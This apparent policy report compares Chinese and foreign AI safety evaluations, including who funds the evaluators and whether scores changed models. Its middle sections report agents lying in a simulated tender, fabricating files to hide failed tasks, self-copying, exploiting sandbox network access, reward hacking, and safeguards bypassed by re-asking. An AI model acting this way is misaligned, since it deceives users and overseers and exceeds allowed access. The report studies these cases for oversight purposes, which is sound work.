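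The laboratory added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench for a 2026 edition of its risk analysis. It also found that contaminating as little as 1 to 5 percent of the data made models dishonest on unrelated subjects, a risk for any company that trains on data it has bought or collected in bulk. The laboratory began to study agents that expand their own memory and tools, and agents in online communities such as Moltbook.

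### Where Chinese and foreign results agree

Chinese and foreign evaluators agree most clearly on jailbreaks. CAICT found that coding models rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced attacks, which is consistent with the American results on DeepSeek. In July 2026 AI Under Heaven, a newsletter by Colville at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported that UK AISI had got around DeepSeek's cyber safeguards simply by asking again.

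Concordia AI also agrees with CAISI that the GPT and Claude families have the best safeguards. CAISI's ranking is harder to dismiss as trade policy when a Chinese group reached much the same one. Concordia AI's results for Grok are close to Cisco's, which supports the view that the developer matters more than the country. Concordia AI found that open-weight and closed models are generally about equally safe, which seems at odds with the wide gap CAISI found between Chinese and American models. But Concordia AI covered 15 developers, while CAISI compared a few Chinese models with the strongest American ones.

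Evaluators in both countries have found deception as well. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that describe deception, self-copying or similar behavior in agents running on Chinese models. To win a simulated business tender, agents built on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models lied about their abilities, and they kept lying when told to try again. Other agents fabricated files to hide that they had failed a task. Most of these cases come from experiments, many designed to provoke failures, and Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, said that American laboratories see the same warning signs and that the Chinese systems are less capable.

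Some developers report related problems themselves. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found technical papers from Chinese companies that describe agents exploiting network access their sandboxes allowed, and in some cases crashing internal infrastructure. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in a June 2026 paper that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". At least one of the companies has therefore published work on this part of the state's risk framework, though Alibaba has the same commercial reasons to study it as DeepSeek.

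Chinese evaluators have gone further than the foreign governments in testing for biological risk. The foreign governments' published tests of Chinese models did not measure whether the models could give accurate help with biological weapons. The Shanghai laboratory tested whether DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models could correct laboratory protocols, and Concordia AI tracked rising biological risk in Tencent's models a year before Tencent reported a low score for Hy4. Repeating those tests on Hy4 would be a useful check on Tencent's own report.

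### Who pays, and who sees the results first

CAICT and the laboratory both have state backing. It is unclear who funds Concordia AI's platform, or whether companies pay CAICT for its assessments. If they do, CAICT has a reason to please them, in addition to its ties to Alibaba and Tencent.

None of the three evaluators is known to get results before a model's public release. The laboratory tested only models available by July 10, 2025, and published its findings that month. Concordia AI ranks foreign and Chinese models together, which would be difficult if it depended on early access from each developer. CAICT might get access to a new model before release if a company registered it, but there is no sign that this has happened.

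Officials probably see some test results before the public does. CAICT released results of its coding test in July 2025 but did not publish them in full until that November. ChinAI points out that CAICT's 2025 report on AI governance had four authors, including people from the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so CAICT's findings can reach both ministries quickly. It is reasonable for officials to see dangerous details first, but the public then cannot tell whether anyone acted on them.

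Zhipu published a list of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, saying that all of them were already public. It later removed the list, and its website now says that future findings will come out through state vulnerability databases, according to Colville. Chinese rules already govern how companies disclose such flaws. If officials treated safety test results the same way, evaluators would have to report a dangerous model to the state before, or instead of, warning its users.

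Of the three evaluators, Concordia AI is the most open about individual developers. People's Daily and a newspaper published by Xinhua both covered its platform, so officials and company managers in China could read about its rankings in the state press.

### Did a score change a model?

Concordia AI's platform cannot have caused the decline in DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's risk indices, because the models had improved before the platform existed. It might have contributed to the improvement in misuse safeguards in early 2026, since developers had seen its first rankings by then. But they had also seen CAISI's report on DeepSeek and Cisco's comparison of open models, and the companies have not said which of these, if any, they took into account.

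CAICT's coding test is more likely to have influenced the limits on cyberattack skills that Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced in autumn 2026. It measured malicious code, which those limits are meant to reduce, and nine of its 15 models were Alibaba's. But the test came more than a year before Alibaba's announcement, while the commerce ministry's draft export ban on AI that writes malicious code came only a month before.

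The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese models and found that developers had published safety results at or before launch for only nine. Outsiders can therefore rarely see whether developers find and fix problems before releasing a model.

No Chinese evaluator can order a developer to delay a model. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who led the drafting of one proposed AI law, has argued that China's cabinet should have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI systems under strict conditions. According to AI Safety in China, he had potential superintelligent systems in mind. To use that power, the cabinet would need evidence that a particular model was dangerous. The Shanghai laboratory's red lines are the closest China has to a test that could provide it. The laboratory has not announced that any model has crossed one, so nobody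 knows how a Chinese developer would respond.

Without naming individual models, CAICT could show whether its coding test had any effect by repeating it on the newest coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and reporting whether people without expertise still get working attack code in about a third of attempts.
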